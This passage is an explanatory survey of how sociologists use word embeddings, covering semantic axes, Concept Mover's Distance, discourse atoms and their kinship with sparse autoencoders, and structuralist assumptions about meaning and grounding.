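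The researchers also tried to select axes from the data. Early in the project they tested every pair of antonyms in WordNet, a digital dictionary, and found that steroidal–nonsteroidal explained the most variance across the whole vocabulary. They concluded that the variance along an axis is a poor guide to its importance in social life and that researchers have to use theory to choose the axes. They took all five of their class axes from existing theories of class, so they could measure how those five related to one another but could not discover a sixth.

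## Other sociological uses of word embeddings, 2019 to 2024

Kozlowski and colleagues projected single words onto axes taken from theories of class. Other sociologists used word embeddings to place whole documents, to compare groups defined by both race and gender, and to find directions without first choosing opposed words. Stoltz and Taylor sort such studies by what the researcher holds fixed. A researcher can follow the same words through several embeddings, each trained on the texts of a different period or author, or keep a single embedding and see where different documents fall in it. They compare the first method to early astronomers watching the stars change position with the seasons, and the second to sailors finding their ship's position from the stars on a given night.

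### The same words in different spaces

To illustrate the first approach, Stoltz and Taylor compared "immigration" with other words in embeddings of American English for each decade from the 1880s. Its cosine similarity with "crime" was lowest in the 1890s, at 0.076, and highest in the 1990s, at 0.344. They also compared it with "job", "family" and "school". In the 1990s the closest of these was "school", at only 0.087.

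They then placed "immigrants" and "citizens" on axes for race, class and morality, built from Kozlowski and colleagues' word pairs. In every decade "citizens" lay nearer the white end of the race axis and "immigrants" nearer the black end. But on the morality axis, "immigrants" generally moved towards the good end and came closest to it from the 1980s on. This is compatible with the growing link with crime because the two numbers measure different things. The cosine between "immigrants" and "crime" rises whenever the words appear in the same kind of text, including articles that deny any connection between them. The morality axis subtracts whatever the words for good and evil have in common, so it responds less to the topic and more to the judgment.

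Andrei Boutyline, Alina Arseniev-Koehler and Devin Cornell took the same approach to gender and education in *School, Studying, and Smarts* (2023). They used about 200 million words of American print media from 1930 to 2009. Women caught up with men in education during this period and then overtook them, so the researchers could study what happens to stereotypes when the facts behind them reverse. Of the six gender associations they tracked, those of social skills and problem behaviour stayed about the same. School and studying became more strongly associated with women. Intelligence and unintelligence both became more strongly associated with men, and the trend for intelligence was almost a mirror image of the trend for studying.

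Both intelligence and unintelligence became more strongly associated with men, so the results don't simply show that writers credited girls with effort and boys with brilliance. The researchers connect their findings to theories in which particular stereotypes change so that a broader distinction between men and women can survive.

In her dissertation, *Measuring and Modeling Cultural Meaning in Language*, Ashelman (2022), who had earlier published as Arseniev-Koehler, measured the gender associations of 460 job titles in the *New York Times* from 2002 to 2007. Titles with a gendered ending, such as "policewoman", had stronger gender associations than titles without one, but many titles without one also leaned towards one gender. She first used fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its strings of letters, so the vector for "policewoman" would partly reflect "woman" regardless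 of how journalists used the title. The pattern also appeared with word2vec, which treats each title as a single unit.

### Concept Mover's Distance

Sociologists usually measure how much a document has to do with an idea by counting keywords. An article about visas and border crossings then scores zero if it never contains the word "immigration". In *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024) point out that in many corpora at least half of the distinct words occur only once or twice, and that long documents are more likely than short ones to contain any given keyword.

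Stoltz and Taylor's Concept Mover's Distance, which they introduced in 2019, gives every word in the document some weight. It treats the document as a cloud of points in a fixed embedding and calculates the least cost of moving the whole cloud to the concept. The concept is a tiny document of its own, often a single word. If F(p,q) is the amount of weight that moves from word p in the document to word q in the concept, the distance is

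min Σ F(p,q) · (1 − cos(**p**, **q**))

The total amount leaving p must equal p's share of the document, and the total arriving at q must equal q's share of the concept. The shares add up to 1 in both the document and the concept, so a novel can be compared with a single word.

In the sentence "the mourners carried the coffin", ignoring "the", the cosines with the concept "death" might be 0.5 for "mourners", 0.1 for "carried" and 0.6 for "coffin". Each word's distance from "death" is one minus its cosine, and each word has a third of the weight, so the sentence's distance is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3, or 0.6. For "the children carried the basket", with cosines of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the distance is 0.9. A keyword count for "death" would be zero for both sentences.

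When the concept is a single word, all of the document's weight must go to that word, so there is nothing to minimise, and the distance is one minus the average cosine between the document's words and the concept. The minimum matters when the concept has several words. If the concept is "immigration" and "school" together, half of the document's weight must go to each. Suppose a document consists of "border" and "teacher", where "border" has a cosine of 0.6 with "immigration", "teacher" has a cosine of 0.6 with "school", and the crossed pairs have cosines of 0.1. The best plan matches "border" with "immigration" and "teacher" with "school", which gives a distance of 0.4. If the document instead consists of "border" and "visa", with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with "immigration" and 0.1 each with "school", one of the two words must go to "school", and the smallest possible distance is 0.65. A document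 therefore needs words from both subjects to score well.

In their first study, Stoltz and Taylor measured how closely each of Shakespeare's plays engages with "death" and found a linear association with the number of bodies in the play. They later measured engagement with "immigration" in about 204,000 articles from 18 American news organisations. Engagement rose around predictable events, such as the June 2015 speech in which Donald Trump announced his candidacy. Engagement with "immigration" and "school" combined peaked between late 2014 and the middle of 2015, when the Obama administration was trying to extend a programme for people who had arrived as children, whose conditions included schooling. These results are unsurprising, so they are a useful check on the method.

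The same calculation can compare two ordinary documents. Stoltz and Taylor compared news articles from 2016 and 2017 with 986 press releases from two far-right and two left-wing organisations concerned with immigration. Immigration articles from right-leaning outlets resembled the right-wing releases more than the left-wing ones. Those from left-leaning outlets resembled both sets equally and, except in early 2016, resembled each set more than the right-leaning articles did. Stoltz and Taylor see this as evidence that the right had polarised more than the left. But an article that quotes a press release to refute it also resembles it. Stoltz and Taylor acknowledge that the comparison can't show who borrowed from whom, because the press releases date from 1998 to 2020.

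Another difficulty is that opposites lie close together in an embedding, so a document full of words about goodness would also score highly on "evil". To solve this, Stoltz and Taylor add a semantic axis to the embedding as if it were another word, then measure how far the document's words must move to reach one end of it. According to Stoltz and colleagues, other researchers have used Concept Mover's Distance to trace class distinctions through nearly a century of etiquette manuals, and to measure how closely 3,660 of the most popular songs in 23 European countries relate to inequality.

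Because the method adds up words, it ignores their order. "The court freed the man and jailed the officer" gets the same score as the same sentence with the man and the officer swapped. Later language models take order into account. One of them, BERT, gives a word a different vector in each sentence. In *Using Machine Learning to Uncover the Semantics of Concepts*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) used BERT to measure how typical a book is of its genre, based on the book's description. Their measure correlated above 0.85 with average human ratings and matched people's judgments better than earlier measures did.

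### Concept class analysis

Concept class analysis, which Taylor and Stoltz proposed in 2020, aims to group texts that organise a subject in the same way. For example, two newspapers that disagree about immigration might both treat it as a matter of crime and jobs, while a third discusses schools and families. Sociologists call these ways of organising a subject schemas, a term from psychology for the learned mental patterns that people use to interpret what they see and fill in what they don't.

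The idea comes from a method for analyzing surveys that the sociologist Amir Goldberg published in 2011. Suppose one person loves opera, likes rock and is neutral about country music, and another rates every genre two points lower. They disagree about every genre but draw the same distinctions between them. A third person, who loves country and hates opera, draws those distinctions in reverse. Goldberg's method puts all three in one class. Boutyline later simplified it by using the ordinary correlation between two people's answers and ignoring its sign.

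Taylor and Stoltz used documents in place of people and semantic axes in place of survey questions. The researcher chooses the axes and uses Concept Mover's Distance to score every document on each one. Here are four documents with invented scores. A positive score means engagement with the first word of the pair.

| Document | Open–closed borders | Legal–illegal | Skilled–unskilled | Rich–poor |
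|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

A and B have a correlation of 1, because each of B's scores is one higher than A's. A and C have a correlation of −1, which the program treats as 1 because it ignores the sign. D has a correlation of zero with all the others. The program builds a network of documents, using the unsigned correlations as the strengths of the links, and divides it into groups whose members are more strongly linked than chance would predict. It puts A, B and C in the same group. The researcher interprets a group by looking at which axes rise and fall together within it.

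However, the correlations depend on the direction of each axis, which is arbitrary. If the second axis ran from illegal to legal, all the scores in that column would change sign. The correlation between A and B would then fall from 1 to 0.89, and the one between A and D would rise from 0 to 0.27. One reversal would matter less with many axes, but Taylor and Stoltz's examples have only seven. Two unrelated lists of seven random numbers have a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

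Taylor and Stoltz tested the method on simulated scores. They made 120 artificial documents that followed three patterns, created 981 further datasets with increasing amounts of random noise, and checked how well the program recovered the three groups. Agreement averaged 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The program recovered the groups perfectly in 184 datasets, and its worst result was 0.47, so the grouping step tolerates a good deal of noise. Because the simulation used no real text, though, it can't show that an author's schema leaves a recoverable pattern in what the author writes.

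### Race and gender together

Many social categories don't fit on an axis with two ends. Scholars of intersectionality argue that being a Black woman is a distinct social position, with experiences that one can't work out by adding what is true of Black people to what is true of women. The sociologist Laura Nelson (2021) looked for such positions in first-person narratives of the nineteenth-century American South. As Stoltz and colleagues describe her method, she took lists of words for women, men, Black people and white people and averaged the vectors for each of the four combinations of race and gender. She then measured how close each average lay to words about politics, the economy, culture and the home.

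The four groups divided by race in culture and the economy, and by gender in the home. In the narratives, Black men had more authority than white women. White people also had a status through culture that Black people did not, even though opponents of slavery wrote a disproportionate share of the narratives.

Averaging has a limitation that matters for this question. Let **b**, **w**, **f** and **m** be the average vectors for Black people, white people, women and men. If each combination is a plain average of two of them, then

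(**b** + **f**)/2 − (**w** + **f**)/2 = (**b** − **w**)/2 = (**b** + **m**)/2 − (**w** + **m**)/2

The difference between the vectors for white women and Black women is therefore exactly the same as the difference between those for white men and Black men, whatever the narratives contain. The cosines can still differ a little because the four averages have different lengths. But each vector is still a sum of race and gender, and intersectionality is the claim that adding the two is not enough. A vector trained on the phrase "Black women" as a single unit could capture something the sum misses, if the phrase is common enough in the corpus.

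Stoltz and colleagues show another way to measure concepts with more than two ends. For each of several categories, they average the vectors of a few words and subtract the average for the other categories, which gives a direction for that category. They tried this on the senses, with words such as "smell" and "nose" for one and "taste" and "tongue" for another. They then took words that people had rated as belonging strongly to one sense and checked whether they scored in the top 30% of the embedding's two million words on that sense's direction. All the words for hearing and smell did, as did 84.5% of those for touch, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

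### A newspaper reader with no earlier life

Most sociologists who used word embeddings used them to measure concepts. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, also used word2vec to model how a person might absorb associations about body weight from a newspaper. Earlier research had found that American news coverage presents fatness as unhealthy, immoral and typical of the poor, and that many Americans hold the same views. Researchers knew less about how people learn these views from the news.

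They collected 103,581 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to mid-2016 that contained at least one of nine words, such as "obesity", "diet" and "fitness". They used the version of word2vec that predicts a missing word from its neighbours, the reverse of the skip-gram task. Given "obesity is ? for health", the program averages the vectors of the four visible words and uses that average to predict the missing one.

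Arseniev-Koehler and Foster argue that this way of learning word vectors resembles human learning more than latent semantic analysis does. A reader meets a few words at a time and is sometimes surprised by the next one, whereas latent semantic analysis needs a complete table of counts before it can start. They also note that the rule for adjusting the vectors is a general form of the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of learning in psychology. But they acknowledge that cosine similarity differs from human judgement because it gives every part of a word's meaning equal weight. It therefore rates "overweight" and "underweight" as similar, while people notice mainly that they are opposites. The program also starts from random numbers, with no prior experience, and learns only from these articles.

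They built axes for gender, morality, health and social class and tested each on new words that clearly belonged at one end. Between 92% and 98% of these words fell on the correct side. They then placed 36 words related to weight on the four axes. To check whether the results were stable, they trained 25 models, each on a random 90% of the articles, and counted a result as robust only if it appeared in all 25. Any two of these samples share about nine-tenths of their articles, so this was a weaker test than Kozlowski and colleagues' use of 20 separate parts.

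Nearly all the words for fatness leaned towards women, illness and low social class, and words such as "obese", "obesity" and "overweight" leaned towards immorality.

| Words | What the models showed |
|---|---|
| obese | almost as feminine as "slender" and "slim" |
| diet, exercise, healthy, unhealthy | feminine too |
| slender | healthy, moral and high class |
| skinny | unhealthy and immoral |
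| thin | immoral on the whole, with no consistent class |
| anorexia, bulimia | unhealthy, immoral and low class |

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster say that "obese" may be feminine because most writing about bodies and health is, which the second row also suggests. The result in the last row conflicts with earlier research, which found that journalists linked anorexia with high social class. The researchers suggest that articles on health in general often discuss money troubles. If so, a word's position on the class axis can reflect nearby financial subjects without showing whom readers imagine.

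The axes also overlapped. The cosine was 0.55 between health and morality and 0.30 between morality and class. The researchers take this as a sign that these judgments reinforce each other. Some of the overlap between health and morality may come from the word list, since they measured morality by purity, with words such as "pristine". The word "fat" was of little use because the newspaper mostly used it for the nutrient, and its neighbours included "carb" and "butterfat".

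Models trained on Google News gave similar results, so the associations aren't specific to one newspaper. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster acknowledge that they did not compare the models' associations about weight with those of readers. They cite an experiment in which people became more prejudiced against fat people after reading certain news articles than after reading an unrelated one. This supports the claim that people learn such attitudes from news, but it doesn't show whether they learn them by anything like word2vec's procedure.

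### Discourse atoms

All the studies so far depended on word lists. In *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to find the directions instead. Their data came from the National Violent Death Reporting System, for which public health workers write narratives summarising police, coroner and medical examiner reports on suicides, homicides and other violent deaths. Most researchers had used only the system's coded categories because there were far too many narratives to read. The team trained word2vec on 568,262 narratives from 2003 to 2017.

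The method rests on an idea from the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora and his colleagues, who wanted to separate the senses of ambiguous words. They argued that the vector for a word like "bank" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. Suppose that a direction for finance is (0.8, 0.6) and one for rivers is (−0.6, 0.8). If writers use "bank" mostly for lenders, its vector might be

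0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.3 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.38, 0.66)

Researchers can identify the two senses of "bank" by using the whole vocabulary, because "loan" and "mortgage" lie close to the first direction and "shore" and "upstream" lie close to the second. They could not identify the senses from the numbers 0.38 and 0.66 alone.

Arora and colleagues called such directions discourse atoms. With K atoms **a₁** to **a_K**, every word vector **w** in the vocabulary is written as

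**w** = α₁**a₁** + α₂**a₂** + … + α_K**a_K** + **e**

where nearly all the weights α are zero for any one word, and **e** is a small error. This is what makes the sum sparse. The algorithm, K-SVD, starts with trial atoms and finds the few that best add up to each word. It then adjusts each atom to fit the words that use it and repeats both steps. In principal components analysis, by contrast, every word has some amount of every component. Atoms can also lie at any angle to one another, and there can be more of them than the space has dimensions.

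Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues tried different numbers of atoms and settled on 225, balancing how coherent the atoms were, how distinct they were from one another and how much of the variation in the word vectors they explained. They read the 25 terms closest to each atom and then named it. They used the name "causal language" for an atom with terms such as "sparked", "triggered" and "culminated". Another atom contained "ate breakfast", "ran errands" and "everything seemed fine", which describe an ordinary morning before a death, a circumstance the official categories don't cover.

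To find the atoms in a narrative, the team used a simple model of how text comes about, also from Arora and colleagues. At each point in a text there is a gist **c**, which is a position in the embedding that drifts slowly as the text goes on. In the simplest version, the probability that the next word is w is

P(w | c) = exp(**c** · **w**) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The form is the same as in skip-gram. Going backwards, one can estimate the gist from the words in a small window. It is roughly the average of their vectors, with weights of

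a / (p(w) + a)

where p(w) is the word's share of the corpus and a is a small constant. If a is 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of the corpus gets a weight of 0.02, while one that makes up 0.01% gets 0.91. The team also subtracted the direction along which the windows as a whole varied most, since it mainly reflects grammar and the general style of the reports. The atom closest to the result became the topic of that window, and as the window moved along, the narrative turned into a sequence of topics.

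Atoms and words share a space, so the researchers could project the atoms onto a gender axis. The most masculine atom was about the military, and the third most masculine was about rifles and shotguns. The most feminine was about sedatives and painkillers. The researchers compared these positions with the recorded sex of the victims in 272,964 deaths. An atom's position on the axis had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how much more often it appeared in women's narratives than in men's. After adjustment for age, race, manner of death and other factors, women's narratives had about half the odds of mentioning rifles or shotguns that men's did, and 2.5 times the odds of mentioning sedatives or painkillers.

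The victims' sex comes from a separate field in the database, so this is a better check than judging whether the atoms look plausible. It isn't fully independent, because a narrative about a woman will contain "she" near the details of her death. The most interesting result, which the researchers had not expected, was that an atom about games was the seventh most masculine. They connect this result with deaths from Russian roulette, choking games and children playing with guns.

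*Talk of Family* later applied discourse atoms to interview transcripts. Two of the researchers named the atoms independently and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Naming the atoms remains a matter of judgment. Kozlowski and colleagues needed theory to choose their axes beforehand, whereas researchers who use atoms have to decide afterwards which atoms matter and what to call them.

### From discourse atoms to sparse autoencoders

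From 2023 on, interpretability researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied a similar decomposition to language models. They train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation **x** as

**x** ≈ **d₀** + f₁**d₁** + f₂**d₂** + … + f_m**d_m**

where **d₀** is a constant vector, **d₁** to **d_m** are learned directions and most of the weights f are zero for any one activation. Apart from the constant, this is the equation for discourse atoms. The reason for using it is the same too. A model's activations seem to mix many concepts in a limited number of dimensions, as the vector for "bank" mixes two senses. Researchers also interpret the directions in much the same way, by looking at the cases that match each one best. For an atom these are the nearest words, and for an autoencoder they are usually the passages in which the direction has the most weight.

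A word embedding gives each word a single vector, so in the violent death narratives "shot" was made of the same atoms whether it meant an injection or a gunshot. An autoencoder works on activations, which depend on context, so it can give "shot" different sets of directions in a clinic and in a robbery. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues could account for context only by averaging the word vectors in a window, and they then assigned each window to a single atom. Researchers who use autoencoders also have to choose a layer or train autoencoders on several, whereas a word embedding has only one space to decompose.

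Autoencoders work at a scale several orders of magnitude larger than K-SVD did. K-SVD fit one vector for each word in a vocabulary, and 225 atoms were enough. Autoencoders train on millions or billions of activations, and in 2024 Anthropic trained one with about 34 million directions on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The sociologists read the nearest examples for each atom, but nobody can do that for so many directions, so researchers often use another language model to write the labels.

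The training differs as well. K-SVD searches for the best few atoms for each word separately, and the weights can be negative. In the basic form of the autoencoder, a single formula gives each weight directly from the activation:

fᵢ = max(0, **eᵢ** · **x** + bᵢ)

The vectors **eᵢ** and the numbers bᵢ are learned along with the directions, and the weights can't be negative. Training reduces the error in reconstructing **x** plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This is much faster than searching separately for each activation, but it can miss a better combination that the search would have found.

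Researchers can also test a direction in a language model by steering with it and checking whether the model's text changes as expected from the direction's label. Sociologists can't test an atom this way because they usually discard the part of word2vec that makes predictions after training. They have to compare the atom with something outside the embedding, such as the sex of the victims.

Neither algorithm can show that the vectors were built from a sparse set of concepts. Both return the best sparse dictionary they can find for any vectors, and the dictionary changes with the number of atoms. With fewer than 225 atoms, the one for rifles and shotguns might have merged with the one for handguns, and the results would not have shown the difference in who owns these weapons.

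## What the studies assumed about meaning

K-SVD finds atoms in any set of vectors, and word2vec produces vectors from any text. Whether the results measure meaning depends on what meaning is. Many sociologists understand meaning through structuralism, which goes back to the lectures of the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, published posthumously in 1916. In *Theoretical Foundations and Limits of Word Embeddings*, Arseniev-Koehler examines three of its premises: that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, that a coherent system underlies the varied ways people speak, and that one can study this system as if it did not change. The engineers who built word embeddings wanted software that handled language well and were not trying to defend a theory of meaning, so she asks how far each premise applies to their work.

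### Meaning as relations

French uses "mouton" for both the animal and its meat, while English has "sheep" for the animal and a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. Saussure pointed out that "sheep" therefore covers less than "mouton". In his view, a word's meaning depends on the other words in the language.

Word embeddings represent a word's meaning through its relations to other words. Training uses only neighbouring words, without definitions or pictures, and a word's vector is informative only when compared with other vectors. Semantic axes add another structuralist idea, the binary opposition. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss emphasised such pairs, like good and evil, in which each concept gets its meaning from its contrast with the other.

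How much structuralism a researcher has to accept depends on how they read the distributional hypothesis. In the weak reading, a word's use correlates with its meaning, whatever meaning is, while in the strong reading, the pattern of use is the meaning, and people learn meanings from it. Caliskan's and Garg's teams needed only the weak reading for their studies of stereotypes, because they used vectors as measuring tools. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster were closer to the strong reading when they treated word2vec as a model of how people learn. The weak reading avoids most objections to structuralism, but researchers who adopt it need evidence that the correlation holds for their own corpus and concept.

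### What Firth and Harris claimed

Researchers often cite Harris and Firth together in support of the distributional hypothesis. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread both and found that their theories differ on what a linguist should study. They also note that the 1990s papers on latent semantic analysis and similar methods generally cited neither man. The citations became more common after word2vec, when the methods were already working.

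Harris wanted to describe which elements of a language occur together, "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". He argued that one could tell from contexts alone that "oculist" is almost the same as "eye-doctor" and only partly like "lawyer". But he denied that language corresponds one-to-one with a separate structure of meaning, and he knew that shared contexts can mislead. For example, "bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person. He also assumed that a community speaks a uniform dialect. The sociolinguist William Labov objected that most New Yorkers were inconsistent even in their own speech. Harris's method therefore offers little to a sociologist who wants to know how meanings differ between classes.

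Firth treated the company a word keeps as one "mode of meaning" among several. He thought analysis should start from the "context of situation", an idea he took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. This context includes the people present, what they say and do, the relevant objects and the effects of the words. Firth's student T. F. Mitchell studied buying and selling at markets in what is now Libya, and related the language to factors such as the traders' class, origins and attitudes. A word embedding draws only on neighbouring words and leaves out the rest of the situation. Brunila and LaViolette argue that Harris's outlook dominates the field, even though it quotes Firth's famous line.

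Researchers can restore some of the context by training a separate model for each decade or community, as Kozlowski and colleagues did, or by giving speakers, places or documents vectors in the same space as the words. Both methods require researchers to know beforehand which parts of the situation matter and to have a record of them.

### The grounding objection

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to achieve, which involves something outside language.

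In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It may manage small talk. If the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because that was the usual reply to similar messages. But if the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to build from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

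Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Recent chatbots give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that a system like the octopus would fail. It doesn't settle the argument, because many of these chatbots also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller's argument covered only systems that learn from text alone. They did say that a program would seem to contradict them if it learned from unmatched texts in two languages and translated as well as one trained on translations, but added that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. If critics can say this of any skill that a program learns from text, no performance can refute the argument.

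The objection matters less for sociologists than for engineers who claim that their models understand language. Bender and Koller accept that mainly social conversation doesn't need grounding in the physical world, and that similarity between words is a "weak reflection" of meaning. Much of what sociologists study is social in this way. Nobody can point to the high status of opera as they can to a coconut, because it exists only through people connecting opera with wealth and refinement in what they say and do. Arseniev-Koehler adds that people can use "royalty" or "epistemic" correctly without any direct experience of what it refers to, so they must have learned part of the meaning from language. Osgood's group had conceded a similar limit, that their scales don't show what a word refers to. But people also learn about the status of opera from ticket prices and evening dress, which an embedding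 reflects only if writers chose to mention them.

Adding other kinds of data can change which words a model places close together. When researchers trained word2vec on text alone, the nearest neighbours of "apple" were "apples", "pear", "fruit" and "berry". In a version also trained on sounds, they were "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew". Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, therefore treat grounding as an empirical question. If enough data of many kinds can replace a body, models should improve on subjects such as colour and smell. Otherwise, those subjects should remain difficult. The evidence so far is mixed. Vision models' measures of colour similarity differ from people's judgements, but chemical data about molecules has helped language models make predictions about smell.

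### One system for every speaker

Saussure separated the language a community shares from what individuals say on particular occasions, and he made the shared system the object of study. A word embedding similarly gives each word one vector for all the writers and occasions in the corpus. It also describes tens of thousands of words with a few hundred dimensions, which can work only if the words share many regularities.

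The studies assumed that culture is much more coherent than sociologists such as Ann Swidler have argued it is. In their view, people use cultural symbols inconsistently, as tools for different purposes. Even a common word like "awesome" means different things to people of different ages and neighbourhoods.

Representing a word with a single vector is a problem when the word has several senses. If "bank" has a cosine of 0.8 with both "river" and "money", it is about 37 degrees from each, so "river" and "money" can be at most 74 degrees apart and must have a cosine of at least 0.28. If "river" and "money" are at a right angle, "bank" can't have a cosine above 0.71 with both. So either the two unrelated words become more similar, or "bank" becomes less similar to at least one of them.

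Later models such as BERT avoid this by giving each occurrence of a word its own vector. Arseniev-Koehler cites a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh, in which a single fixed vector explained, on average, less than 5% of the variation among a word's occurrences. Yet fixed vectors do nearly as well as the newer models on many language tasks. Some of the variation may come from grammar or a word's place in the sentence and have little to do with meaning. In Arseniev-Koehler's view, comparing fixed vectors with the newer ones lets researchers treat coherence as a matter of degree and measure it. The newer models still have no information about who is speaking or why, unless the text gives some sign of it.

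### A language at a standstill

Saussure compared a language to a game of chess, in which one can describe the position on the board without knowing the earlier moves. He used this comparison to separate the study of a language at one moment from the study of its history. Researchers who work with embeddings make the same separation when they stop training and analyse the vectors. Critics, including the sociologist Anthony Giddens, objected that structuralism never rejoined the two studies and so could not explain how the system changes.

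Arseniev-Koehler argues that latent semantic analysis has no mechanism for change because it needs its complete table before it starts, but that word2vec could keep adjusting its vectors with more text, much as people keep learning from what they read and hear.

Studies of historical change usually train a separate model for each decade, so the 1950s model has no influence on the 1960s model. Comparing the models can show that the vector for "gay" moved, but not what caused the move. The alternative is to train one model on texts in chronological order and save copies along the way. But then a word that disappears from print for ten years keeps its old vector, so its meaning seems not to have changed. Vectors may also improve with more training, which can look like a change in meaning.

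### Opposites, straight lines and right angles

Each step in calculating a semantic axis also relies on an assumption. Choosing the two ends assumes that the concept runs between two opposites. An axis from black to white people has no proper place for Koreans or Cherokees, even though "black" and "white" are good opposites as colours. The formula will still give "Korean" a score, and a score near the middle would look like a position halfway between black and white. Associations with both ends also cancel out, as they did for boxing, which was close to both "rich" and "poor". Measuring the distance to each end separately avoids this cancelling, but the researcher still has to choose the ends. Arseniev-Koehler suggests that gender, the most popular test case, may fit the two-ended form unusually well.

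The studies also assumed that the path between the two ends of a dimension is straight and points the same way everywhere. In Euclidean geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. The arrow from "man" to "woman" therefore has an exact parallel starting at "king", and a single direction can stand for gender across the whole vocabulary. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that such an embedding is not "model free", because its geometry suits the dimensions they were looking for. Gender may distinguish jobs in one way and clothes in another. If the gender arrows for jobs and clothes were equally long and at right angles, their average would have a cosine of only 0.71 with each, where 1 means the same direction.

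When two axes are at a right angle, researchers take the concepts to be unrelated. Three invented jobs show why this can be wrong.

| Job | Class | Masculinity |
|---|---|---|
| miner | −1 | 1 |
| clerk | 0 | −2 |
| banker | 1 | 1 |

The products of the two scores for each job sum to zero, so class and masculinity are uncorrelated. Yet a job's class predicts exactly how masculine it is. If the words in an embedding are spread evenly in all directions, the cosine between two axes equals the correlation between the words' positions on them. A pattern like this one would then put class and gender at 90 degrees, so a right angle rules out only a linear relationship.

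Finally, each end of the axis is a word with a single vector, even if the word has several senses. For example, in a space where the first coordinate stands for race and the second for colour, "black" and "white" might have the vectors (0.3, 0.7) and (−0.3, −0.7) if writers mostly use them for colours. On the axis between them, "coal", at (0, 1), has a projection of 0.92 and "gospel", at (1, 0), has only 0.39, so an axis meant to measure race mostly measures colour. Adding more word pairs can correct this only if they don't refer to colour too.

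### Regions and curved spaces

The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a different geometry in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). In his account, a concept such as red is a region in a space whose dimensions are perceptible qualities, such as hue and brightness. The regions for natural concepts have no gaps or dents, so any colour between two reds is also red. One way to draw the regions is to give each concept a typical example and assign every point to the nearest one. If the typical temperatures for cold, warm and hot are 5, 25 and 45 degrees, warm covers 15 to 35 degrees.

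A direction has no borders to mark where a category begins or ends. On an axis from cold to hot, a higher temperature always gets a higher score, but no point marks where warm ends. "Middle class" has a limit at both ends, so the affluence axis can show that one occupation seems richer than another, but not whether people would call either of them middle class.

Gärdenfors's dimensions are tied to perception, which partly answers the grounding objection. But this tie also makes them hard to extend to sociology, because nobody has listed the dimensions of respectability as they have those of colour. Guilbeault and colleagues regard embeddings as continuing his tradition at the scale of whole corpora. However, word2vec represents each word as a point, and the researcher still has to draw any regions.

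Hierarchies are a reason to curve the space itself. "Colour" covers red, green and blue, and each of these covers many shades. If every term has three narrower ones below it, there are 59,049 terms on the tenth level. Put the most general term at the centre of a flat sheet and each level one unit further out. The circle for the tenth level is only about 63 units long, so the terms on it would be crowded together. In a hyperbolic plane, a surface with constant negative curvature, the length of a circle with radius r is

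2π sinh(r) = π(eʳ − e⁻ʳ)

In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 69,000 units, enough to keep tens of thousands of terms roughly one unit apart. As Kozlowski and colleagues explain, a central point in such a space can be close to many outer points that are not close to one another. A general word needs to relate to its special cases in this way.

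In hyperbolic space, infinitely many lines through a point never meet a given line, so no single arrow at "king" is the parallel of the one from "man" to "woman". This makes analogies and semantic axes much harder to define. The extra room in hyperbolic space also helps most when there are few dimensions, because a flat space with 300 dimensions already has far more room than a flat sheet.

### Public culture and personal culture

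An embedding of newspaper articles describes meaning in the articles, while a psychologist's test records meaning in people's minds. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster use "frames" for structures of meaning in texts and "schemata" for those in minds. In the 1990s, for example, reporting on a study of rising body weight popularised the metaphor of an "obesity epidemic", which people now take literally. The printed phrase is part of public culture, and a reader's alarm at seeing a heavy person is part of personal culture.

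Readers need both an article's frames and their own existing schemata to make sense of it. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster note that a reader with no schemata might adopt the frames almost unchanged. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so it has no schemata before training. Training it on the articles can therefore show that they contain enough information for a simple learner to associate fatness with immorality.

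A match between a survey and an embedding trained on news articles can't show that people learned an association from the news. They may have learned it from their parents or at school, as the journalists may have, and a match is equally likely in either case. The model also pools a hundred thousand articles, far more than most people will ever read on the subject. Experiments that vary what people read, like the one on news articles and prejudice against fat people, are better evidence of how reading affects people.

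### Culture as a measurable field

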